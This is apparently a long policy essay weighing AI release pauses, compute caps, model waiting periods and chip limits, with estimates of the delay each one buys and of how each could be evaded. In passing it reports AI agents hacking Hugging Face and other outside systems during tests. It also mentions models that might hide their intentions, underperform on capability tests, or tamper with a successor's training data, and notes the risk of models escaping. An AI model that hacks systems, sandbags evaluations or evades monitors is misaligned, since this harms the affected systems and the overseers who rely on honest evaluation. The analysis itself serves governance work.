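Suppose one of the models along the way is the first that can do serious damage. The table compares how much time people would have to prepare for it, depending on how far ahead of today's best model it is. A "similar" model is at most 3.5 points weaker than the dangerous one, a gap of about three months at the usual rate.

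| Dangerous model's lead over today's best | Arrival with steady progress | Arrival with pause and catch-up | Time with similar models, steady progress | Time with similar models, pause and catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | Month 3 | Month 7.5 | 3 months | 7.5 months |
| 7 points | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 14 points | Month 12 | Month 12 | 3 months | 1.5 months |

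If the danger is very close, the pause helps everyone. If it is 7 points away, people who only need time get three extra months, while people who need similar models to work on lose half the time they would have had. If it is 14 points away, nobody gains and the second group still loses. Beyond 14 points, the two paths are the same, so the pause helps only if it changes what people work on, for instance if the company gives its idle researchers safety work.

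Few kinds of work fall entirely into one group. Suppose that a month of safety research on older models is worth some fraction w of a month on similar ones. For the model 7 points ahead, steady progress gives three months of each kind, and the pause gives 7.5 months on older models and 1.5 on similar ones. The pause is better if

7.5w + 1.5 > 3w + 3,

which means that w must be more than a third. For the model 14 points ahead, the pause is never better, whatever the value of w.

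Under a six-month release pause, by contrast, the company's own safety researchers lose nothing. People outside the company get a model 3.5 points ahead three months late, but they still get one 7 points ahead in month 6, without having had any time with a similar model.

### What people can do without the newest models

After OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Sam Altman said the company might have to pace development to give "enough time for society to harden", according to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an August 2026 post. He also confirmed that OpenAI had paused training on the models involved. That suggests the models were still in development, in which case a release pause would not have prevented the hack.

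Hardening computer systems takes a lot of time that better AI can't save. A hospital has to test each software fix, find an hour when it can take its records system offline, and replace old machines that nobody can repair. But a better model makes the flaws much easier to find, so defenders gain most when they get a new model before attackers do. During a release pause, companies can give defenders that lead by offering early access to trusted partners, whereas a training pause leaves defenders with the same tools as everyone else. Companies have to limit early access to a few partners because attackers could use the same model.

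Writing rules mostly needs time too. Legislators have to draft and negotiate, and an agency has to hire people who can test models. The pause supporter who wrote the August post concluded that people should draft laws in advance for the most likely incidents and pass them when one occurs. That is sensible, but it doesn't need a pause, and it means writing rules for models that hardly anyone outside the companies has used.

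Alignment research is the hardest case. One reader of the post thought that the value of a pause depends on whether alignment work on one model transfers to the next. If it doesn't, the reader expected disaster with or without a pause. If it does, the reader thought a pause would let researchers experiment for longer and separate good techniques from bad ones without pressure to launch a product. As a historical test, the reader asked whether years of experiments on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could have produced techniques that would have prevented the Hugging Face hack. The reader didn't know, and considered that unfortunate because so much depends on the answer.

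Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would make alignment research worse by confining it to models like GPT-4 or weaker. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists a related objection, that safety work is probably best done just before someone builds the AI it is meant to make safe. Both objections imply that w is small. Nobody has measured w, and it probably varies a lot between kinds of safety work. A method for reading a model's internal workings might carry over well to its successors, while a list of the ways one model cheats on its tests might be out of date within months.

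The value of a pause also depends on who does the research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that human alignment researchers are so scarce and slow that they would need a very long time to solve a hard version of the alignment problem. He would rather have AI models do much of the work. For that to happen during a pause, researchers would need capable models and enough chips to run them, and a month of pause would be more useful once the models were good enough to help.

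### When a delay is worth most

Carlsmith estimates how much a delay must reduce the risk from AI to justify the harm of waiting. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. He also assumes a 0.1% yearly risk that something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation's future. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, each year of delay prolongs them. Carlsmith concludes that another year is worth it if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The low end applies to someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, and the high end to someone who cares mainly about people alive now.

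That threshold is low, and he expects a delay to meet it easily for at least a few years, while researchers are still solving the easier problems. The threshold would be higher if he used the figures of Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, who puts the average person's yearly risk of death at 2.5%. Carlsmith thinks that is too high, but he agrees with Bostrom that the decision depends mostly on how fast the risk of catastrophe is falling, and much less on how high it is. Even if that risk is 99%, waiting another year achieves little if research has stalled.

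This calculation assumes that the delay lasts. If development catches up fully within a year, and superintelligence is more than a year away, it arrives on the original date and none of those 60 million people die because of the pause. Most of the usual benefit of waiting also disappears, leaving only the extra time before the delayed models are released and whatever people built or learned during the pause that they would not have otherwise.

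A pause just before dangerous models appear is therefore worth much more than an earlier one, if someone can tell when that is. Carlsmith's priority is having the ability to slow down in case the evidence for doing so gets stronger. The industry's letter on pacing takes a similar position. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* reads it as a case for building the option to slow down, and adds that actually slowing down should not be taken lightly. Carlsmith also gives a reason to pause earlier. The world may be more dangerous during a later pause, because AI will have made biological weapons easier to create.

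Six months may be far too short. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and doubts that companies are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing some of the research. If so, a short pause could still help protect hospitals and power grids from the next few models, but it would do little to solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. Carlsmith warns against imagining a single pause in which researchers make great progress before the race resumes unchanged. He prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability.

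### The cost of a sudden change

People adapt to AI partly by using it. A school that has dealt with one generation of models knows something about the next, and a regulator who has handled small accidents is better prepared for a large one. A pause followed by a leap gives them time but takes away this practice. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post in favour of pacing, raises the opposite concern, that enormous progress in a very short period will strain an already fragile society. It argues for slowing down a little so that people can adapt.

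The two concerns are compatible, because the strain on institutions depends on how much change they face in a given time. In the example above, the company gains 14 points in the six months after its pause, instead of the usual 7. After a release pause, the public gets 7 points in one day. Carlsmith likewise counts such overhangs as one way restraint could do harm, since built-up progress could hit a civilisation that has not adapted to it.

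Some of this practice consists of harmful accidents, though. If an intermediate model would help criminals empty bank accounts, banks might learn a lot from its release, but letting them test it in private first would do less harm. Losing the practice matters most for slower and more scattered effects, such as changes in jobs or in how children learn, which a few months of private testing would not reveal.

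A release pause also makes development harder for outsiders to follow. Ordinary users find faults that developers miss, and independent researchers can study any model on sale. During a pause, both groups would have to rely on company reports and the few evaluators with access to learn about newer models. This would matter less if outsiders could inspect internal models. The loss of outside scrutiny is partly why Patel wants companies to release each model before using it to build the next one.

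In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the political analyst Anton Leicht calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. He would avoid the sudden change by pacing development, which means choosing a speed and adjusting it to how well institutions are coping. If the company in the example worked at half speed, the model 7 points ahead would arrive in month 12, and researchers would have six months with similar models instead of 1.5. This improves both the delay and the time with similar models, but only because development doesn't catch up afterwards. Pacing requires a limit that keeps working, and Leicht concedes that nobody yet knows what it would mean in practice.

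### Why a long pause is hard to lift

In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett feared that a pause might never end, partly because of the prospect of the kind of leap Cowen describes. People who expect this leap may keep extending the ban, which makes the leap larger still, or they may lift the ban only very slowly.

Barnett added that supporters of a pause might demand proof that a new model is safe, and that nobody knows how to provide it. A model might hide its intentions even under close examination. Temporary bans had outlasted their purpose before. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended legal restrictions that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

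His mechanism is plausible for a training pause, where nobody can know what the stored chips will produce until someone uses them. It is weaker for a release pause, because the finished models already exist and evaluators can measure the jump in advance. With every model they finish, companies also have more to gain from ending the pause, and they are much richer than they were in 2023. The public might still see a 28-point gap after two years and decide it prefers the models it has. Releasing the models in stages could reduce the fear of such a large jump.

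### Would a pause reward the wrong people?

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation with antra, a contributor at the AI group Anima Labs, who thinks AI development is too fast but that a pause would make matters worse. Antra's main reason is the incentive to cheat, since a secret AI model is useful every day, while most banned weapons are of little use if they have to be kept secret. Antra doubts that anyone could restrict the training of new models for more than three or four years before someone cheated.

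The argument about research budgets is less familiar. Antra claims that few people now invest seriously in AI designs that need much less compute, because investors expect the leading labs to get there first by building larger data centres. Limiting large training runs would change that. Talented people who had given up on competing with the leaders would see a chance. They could work with a few billion dollars and an amount of compute small enough to hide.

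One reader replied that nobody can hide a data centre that draws several gigawatts. Antra answered that research into better designs doesn't need one. Another reader asked why efficiency should become more profitable just because scaling had stopped, since companies already pursue both. They do, but a company with money to spend and no permission to train larger models would probably spend more on whatever was still allowed. Antra seems right about the direction of the effect, though the post contains no evidence about its size.

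Carlsmith considers hidden progress in methods one of the biggest uncertainties about restraint. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped completely, a rival with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. In six months, the compute needed would fall only by a factor of about 1.7, so a rival would need almost 60% of the leader's compute to catch up. A short pause therefore gives secret projects little opportunity. Carlsmith also notes that methods might improve more slowly during a pause, with fewer people and chips working on them, though AI-driven research could have the opposite effect.

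Antra's case against long pauses is also political. A pause needs good laws, honest inspections and useful research, among other things, and any one failure would ruin it. If there were five such steps, each with an 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. A reader objected that the chances are not independent. People serious enough to agree on a pause would probably be serious about inspections too. If the five steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance of success would be 80%. The real chance is presumably between these two figures.

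Most of this concerns limits on training. A release pause has less effect on research budgets, because companies are still allowed to build larger models. Each company would want to have the best model when releases resumed, so it might move product staff to capability research. But a company could also spend an extra month on safety tests without losing customers to a rival's launch during the pause. Which effect was stronger would probably depend on whether companies had to pass those tests before they could sell anything.

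### What a slower frontier does for the companies

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, is dismissive of predictions of doom. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that the companies calling for slower progress are sincerely concerned about safety, but he argues that a slowdown would also suit them. Models have improved so fast, he says, that they have opened several gaps, which he calls overhangs, and the leading labs would benefit from time to close them.

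He begins with a "capability overhang", meaning that models can already do far more than most people have found a use for. Thompson discovered this when he began writing software with AI agents and started more projects than he finished. To be useful as an agent, a model also needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. In March, Thompson thought that labs would earn high profits by building the model and the harness together. He is now less sure, because he built a harness himself and Microsoft now uses its own, which can switch between models from different companies. Slower progress at the frontier would give the labs time to improve their products, but it would give Microsoft the same time to improve its harness.

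During a release pause, this gap would shrink for the models already on sale, because hospitals and law firms would learn to use them without having to start again with a new model every few months. Meanwhile, the gap between those models and the unreleased ones inside AI companies would grow. When releases resumed, customers would be better at using AI in general, but the new model would be much further ahead of the last one they knew.

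Venkatesh Rao, a writer on technology and management, goes further and recommends slower progress to people who want AI to advance quickly. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) adapts a saying from military training: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true if careful development avoids accidents and the halts they cause. OpenAI stopped some or all of its frontier training for 25 days in 2026, about 7% of the year. If working 5% more slowly had prevented those halts, the company would have lost slightly less time overall. A 10% slowdown would have lost it more time than the halts did.

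The case for careful work is stronger if a bad accident could lead a government to shut down development for a year. Suppose that careful work cut the yearly chance of such a shutdown from 20% to 5%. On average, that would save about eight weeks of progress a year, enough to justify working up to 15% more slowly. But this estimate assumes that every week of a halt is lost for good. If development caught up fully after each halt, as Cowen's argument suggests it might, halts would delay progress little in the long run, and avoiding them would do little to justify working more slowly.

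## Which limits would slow development itself?

During a release pause, a company can still use its chips, researchers and newest models to develop AI. To slow development, a limit has to restrict at least one of these. Most proposals from 2026 aim to control the pace of development rather than halt it completely.

The idea became prominent in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement asks for the ability to slow down if that becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that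 it does not call for a stop or a pause.

The signatories turned to the government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma because all the companies might prefer a slower race, but any that slows down first loses ground to the rest. IFP, a think tank, suggests conditional pacing, in which the government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and talent to other work, such as serving customers.

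### Leicht's three types of pacing

Leicht distinguishes three types of pacing and wants to combine them in sequence:

- Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, such as compute.
- Safety gates stop further development until a company meets a safety standard. The perplexity limit proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist is largely a gate, because it would end once monitoring had improved enough.
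- Speed limits allow only so much progress in a given time.

Leicht separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone could oppose strict safety rules and still want slower progress, so that people who defend computer systems have time to deal with one model before the next arrives. He also warns that politicians who have no good method ready will use a blunt one, such as a ban on deploying new models. That is a release pause, so if Cowen is right, politicians would go through a political fight over a measure that doesn't slow development.

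Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on. Leicht mentions that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving more of Meta's compute from research to serving customers. But Leicht thinks companies could get around such limits fairly easily, so the most detailed proposal for such a limit starts with record-keeping.

### Audit the compute, then cap research

Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, a company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours, chip type and person or customer responsible. AI classifiers and human staff then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. The company publishes the share of computing used for each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks the figures. Larsen and Dean want misreporting to carry penalties, for example by making the figures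 part of a company's financial disclosures.

The second part of the proposal moves compute away from capability research. Larsen and Dean illustrate it with these rounded shares.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research with little effect on capability, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
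| Idle | 7% | 7% |

With the part of the customers' share that companies also train on, the capability total is 66% before the change and 20% after it.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (the extremely fast progress they expect once AI does most AI research) by a year. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from their group, the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect that AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Larsen and Dean do not think a year is enough, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

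### What if total compute keeps growing?

A 15% cap leaves capability research with 15/66, or 23%, of the compute it would otherwise have. But 15% of a growing total is also a growing amount. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, its capped research is back to its original amount of compute after

ln(66/15) / ln 4 ≈ 1.07 years,

or about 13 months. From then on it continues to grow fourfold a year, always 13 months behind.

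The table shows what happens to such a company under the earlier model, in which methods normally improve threefold a year. It assumes that compute is the only input to research, that doubling the experiments doubles the research effort, and that training runs shrink in proportion to everything else. Research compute is set to 1 just before the cap begins.

| Years under the cap | Research compute without a cap | Research compute with the cap | Delay while the cap holds | Delay left if the cap ends |
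|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 10.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 2 | 16 | 3.6 | 12.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 3 | 64 | 14.5 | 12.6 months | 5.5 months |

So a limit set at a fixed percentage delays development by about a year, however long the limit lasts. That is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate, though theirs is about progress that AI researchers drive, which this simple model leaves out. If total compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the delay would approach 19 months.

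Cowen's argument applies to the last column. When the cap ends, the company can move its chips back from customers to research, which immediately gives research 4.4 times as much compute. After a one-year cap, the delay falls from 10.5 months to 3.3 as soon as the company has trained a model with those chips. A year later, the delay is less than three weeks. Investment would also be easier to sustain than in a release pause, because the company could sell its newest models and would have far more chips to serve them.

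A stricter rule could prevent research compute from growing back. To keep it constant while total compute grows fourfold each year, the cap would have to fall from 15% to below 4% after one year and to about 1% after two. A fixed limit in chip-hours would do the same without annual revisions. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) also considers minimum compute shares of 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. These would leave at most 5% for capability research, and the delay would approach 22 months.

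Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether the delay is what matters. In this economic model, a company divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute to safety research delays new capabilities only if it comes from capability research. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, an early shift of compute from customers to safety research cuts it to 51%. The best rule tested that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. These figures depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows, and on a limit on how much service customers may lose. Still, they are a reason to care where the freed chips go, and in Larsen and Dean's example, most go to customers.

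### How a company could cheat on a cap

The simplest way to evade a limit on capability research is to give the research another name. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore prefer a definition of capability work that is too broad to one that is too narrow. If auditors could not reliably recognise real safety research or narrow product development, the exemptions for such work could also be removed.

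Larsen and Dean would have each report describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. Suppose a company hid capability work worth 2% of its total compute in the 11% set aside for other research. The chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions would concern a hidden project is

1 − (1 − 2/11)^30,

which is more than 99%. Whether a reader would recognise it from the company's own description is less certain.

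A company could also hide research entirely, by running it on someone else's chips or disguising it as service to customers who do not allow their conversations to be stored. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic audit would not hold up under the pressure of a real slowdown, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%. The delay would then be close to ten months instead of 13.

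Publishing the figures could be useful even before there is a cap, because a company that slowed down could prove it. That would make it easier for its competitors to slow down too.

### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had considered the 2023 pause letter premature because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. According to Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, he changed his mind because AI models had begun to help build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and the industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. According to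 Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the heads of several rival companies agreed within hours, Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented, and Washington called it a hoax.

The second essay, from November 30, turns this into an outline for legislation. Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposals include a safety gate, which would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He also proposes limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement through the 60- to 90-day wait before a company uses a new model for AI research. The wait would apply only to significantly more capable models, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

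Anthropic calls its own 14-day wait an experiment, and it may still use a new model for safety and security work during that time. The wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A waiting period leaves all the chips in use, so compute accumulates as fast as before, but the company never has more unused progress in its models than it makes during one wait. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 90-day wait holds back about 3.5 points and a 14-day wait about half a point. If the rule ended, the AI models that do the company's research would improve by that much at once.

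A company could evade a waiting period by improving a model in small steps, none of which is "significant" enough to trigger it. It might also use an unfinished model for research and declare its training complete later. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that staff could get research help from the public version of a restricted model, or from a competitor's model. Enforcing a waiting period therefore requires much the same audited records as a compute cap, showing which model ran on which chips and for what purpose.

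### Is the wait too short?

The AI Futures Project likes waiting periods but considers Amodei's too weak. Lifland reports the group's estimates of how much such periods would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

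These are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. In August the group had suggested letting companies use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Lifland himself would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China in the meantime.

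Häggström (2026) criticizes Amodei's plan more bluntly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had already compared the plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After the second essay, he thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to a 12-week delay, and only if research stopped during each wait.

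The criticism of the 14 days seems fair if the aim is to gain time. But Amodei presents them as a small first step, and Lifland sees some value in a company practising the technique before it matters more. Anthropic will at least learn how hard it is to stop its own researchers from using its best model.

The AI Futures Project's *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares waiting periods with compute caps and finds caps similarly good or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more of its effect later. This makes sense because a ban on using the newest model slows research more when models do more of the research. The post recommends using both if that is politically feasible.

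### Patel's amendment

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, supports the waiting period but wants it to start at public release and last at least 90 days.

If companies were barred from using unreleased models to build new ones, a pause in releases would slow development itself. Under its current policy, Anthropic has to wait only 14 days before using an unreleased model to build better ones, even while its pause in general releases lasts.

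Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. If a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, he sees no reason to trust them to catch thousands of agents tampering with the next model's training data. He would let companies take time to build safeguards. The public version could also refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it for that.

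He also expects the gap between internal and public models to widen if nobody intervenes, because preparing a model for customers takes work that doesn't contribute to recursive self-improvement, and each release that threatens jobs may provoke the government. Patel cites a leaked letter from the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. The letter also estimates that training, experiments and this internal use take up more than 70% of Anthropic's compute. If that is right, Larsen and Dean's figure of 64% for capability research is plausible for Anthropic.

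AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds most of this convincing but doubts that a trouble-free public release would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for self-improvement. If the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, as Patel suggests, 90 days of public use will reveal little about how the model behaves when it does such research.

A company could also satisfy the rule by releasing a model at a price so high, or with usage limits so strict, that almost no one would use it. And because the company would lose research time every day before release, it would have a reason to rush its safety tests. Patel's rule would therefore need minimum standards for both public access and safety testing. Compute would continue to accumulate, as under Amodei's version, and a company could keep using already released models for research.

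### Limits on chips

A limit on chip supply is the only one of these measures that directly stops compute from accumulating. Under the model used for the cap calculation, a company whose stock of chips stopped growing would improve its methods about twofold in the first year and 1.4-fold in the second, instead of threefold each year. Its overall progress would run at roughly 28% of the usual speed in the first year and 15% in the second.

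But such a limit takes effect slowly, because data centres already under construction would still open. Some take much longer than two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time of Meta's Hyperion at four to five years. Chip limits are therefore a poor tool for anyone who expects AI to automate its own research in 2027.

Even if a limit stopped AI chips from accumulating, the capacity to make them could still grow. Chip factories can switch fairly easily from one design to another, which Second Thoughts describes as the way makers of video-game chips came to supply the AI boom. If a limit applied only to AI chips, factories could make other products and switch back when it ended. Companies could also stockpile chips before the limit began, buy them from smaller owners or rent them abroad. Large data centres, however, are harder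 to hide than a mislabelled experiment.

The chip limits that Amodei supports are aimed at China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three that Amodei backs, the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Such controls affect how much the United States can pace its own development without losing its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the country has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. If both labs devoted 66% of their compute to capability research and only the American lab then capped that share at 15%, it would have about four-fifths as much research compute as its rival, though it would still start with better models and methods. A 19% cap would leave the two roughly level in research compute.

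### A gradual return to full speed

Each of these limits leaves something in store for the day it ends.

| Limit | What builds up | What the company gains when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause | Finished models | Sales of those models |
| 15% cap for a year | Chips that serve customers | 4.4 times as much compute for research |
| 90-day waiting period | One model's worth of unused progress | Better AI researchers, by about 3.5 points |
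| Patel's amendment | Progress in models not yet public for 90 days | Use of all those models for research |
| Freeze on chip growth | Factory capacity and better methods | Faster growth once new chips arrive |

A government could soften the change by lifting a limit in stages. After a one-year cap, for instance, it could raise the permitted share every three months, from 15% to 22%, 31%, 46% and finally 66%. Because total compute would be growing too, research compute would roughly double each quarter. That is much faster than the usual 41% growth, but far more gradual than a 4.4-fold jump in one day. A year after the cap began to lift, the company would be about seven weeks behind the no-pause path, compared with less than three weeks if the cap had ended all at once. Lifting the cap gradually would therefore delay progress by about another month, but give everyone else a year to adjust.

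An obvious way for companies to cheat would be to use the higher share before they were allowed to. They might also push for the later steps to come sooner, since the chips would already be there.

Lifland and colleagues suggest measuring the capability of models, for instance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjusting the limits on compute accordingly. If models improved too fast, regulators could delay the next increase in compute. But a company could make its models perform worse on the tests or withhold its best ones. The Index is also too imprecise to measure progress over short periods. At half the recent rate, models would gain less than two points a quarter, while the error in the difference between two scores is about five points. Regulators would need most of a year to tell whether a company was obeying such a speed limit, and until then they would have to rely on the count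 of chip-hours.

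## What would count as lasting change?

Lifting a limit in stages softens the leap, but development still ends up close to where it would have been. Cowen's condition is that a pause alters the outcome only if some change in the system outlasts it. Read literally, many things would satisfy this. A hospital that replaces its old machines during a pause still has the new ones afterwards. Such repairs protect people from AI, but they have no effect on how AI develops. A change that is supposed to keep development from leaping back has to pass four tests:

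- It survives the end of the pause.
- It reaches development as well as release.
- It binds rivals.
- Outsiders can verify it.

Cowen's condition is that the change survives. Survival is a matter of degree because it depends on who can undo the change. A company can drop its own policy in an afternoon and a president can revoke an order, but repealing a law takes a majority in the legislature.

A rule that covers only releases doesn't change the companies' internal work. If, after a pause, every new model had to wait 30 days for a government review, defenders might get useful warning, but the companies' internal models would improve as fast as before.

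The change has to bind rivals because one company's restraint does little to slow progress at the frontier when others are close behind. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched the record set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about a week later, so if Anthropic had withheld Fable 5.2, customers would have waited only about a week longer for an equally capable model. Countries have longer leads. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

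Rivals will hold back only if they can verify that others are doing the same. In the 2023 comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, one reader argued that a halt announced by a single company or country is not credible without assurances and favours the least responsible competitors.

Several arrangements can pass the tests together even if none passes them all alone. For example, inspectors with no power to limit development can check whether companies obey a limit set by someone else. But a combination that completely fails one test is probably of little use, because companies will exploit the gap.

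### American orders

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The export controls on Anthropic's best models came the same month, and OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

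The export controls did not last. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, counts the episode as the second of three "blips" in the industry's recent history, after the few days in 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and before the companies' own call to slow down in September 2026. The precedent may last longer than the order did, because any American company planning a launch now knows that the government can stop it and will probably be more willing to agree to a request. But a later president could give up the practice just as easily, because it isn't based on any new law.

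The framework applies to release, so a company can train and use a model internally for as long as it likes before showing it to anyone. It is also voluntary, so it binds no developer, least of all a Chinese one. As for verification, The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its testing framework, so outsiders can't tell what the government tests or what would make it object.

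If Congress passed a law based on Amodei's outline, it would clearly cover development and would be much harder to undo than an executive order. According to Lifland, Amodei wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of assessing such risks is still so weak. The law would bind only companies that the United States can regulate.

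### European law

The European Union already has a law, the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. At Anthropic's rate of sales in the third quarter, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion, roughly what the company spent on research computing in five or six weeks in the first half of 2026. A fine alone might therefore not deter it, but losing European customers probably would.

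The EU's AI Act is likely to last, since changing it takes the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. It also binds rival developers better than any US measure does. Any company that offers a model in the EU has to comply, whether American, Chinese or European, though a developer with no European customers can ignore it.

It is less clear whether the Act covers development, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. This exemption matters because several of the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the exemption means the Act doesn't cover such tests. The Commission may disagree. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon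 as December.

Even if the Commission won, it would establish only that it can punish dangerous conduct during development. The Act doesn't limit how fast a company may improve its models, so a careful company could still go at full speed.

### Rules that companies set for themselves

OpenAI's rules cover more of the development process than either government's rules do. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

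Since its September halt, OpenAI has run its frontier training without live internet access. By Cowen's standard this is a lasting change, though a modest one. It makes it harder for a model to escape, and there is no obvious reason it should slow research much. However, OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

These rules have two gaps. The reviews begin only when a model is ready to leave research, which is late if a model still in training can attack another company's systems. The rules also depend on OpenAI, which can change them whenever it wants and supplies most of what outsiders know about them.

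To address the second gap, Amodei committed Anthropic in September to giving independent evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that supervisors work in banks because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Karpf, a scholar of political communication, also doubts that evaluators could stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earned $80,000 for similar work alongside its staff would eventually apply for a job there. If the industry's own funders paid them competitive salaries, they would depend on the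 people they were supposed to check. He compares this to the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed. He also cites the critic SE Gyges, who considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants.

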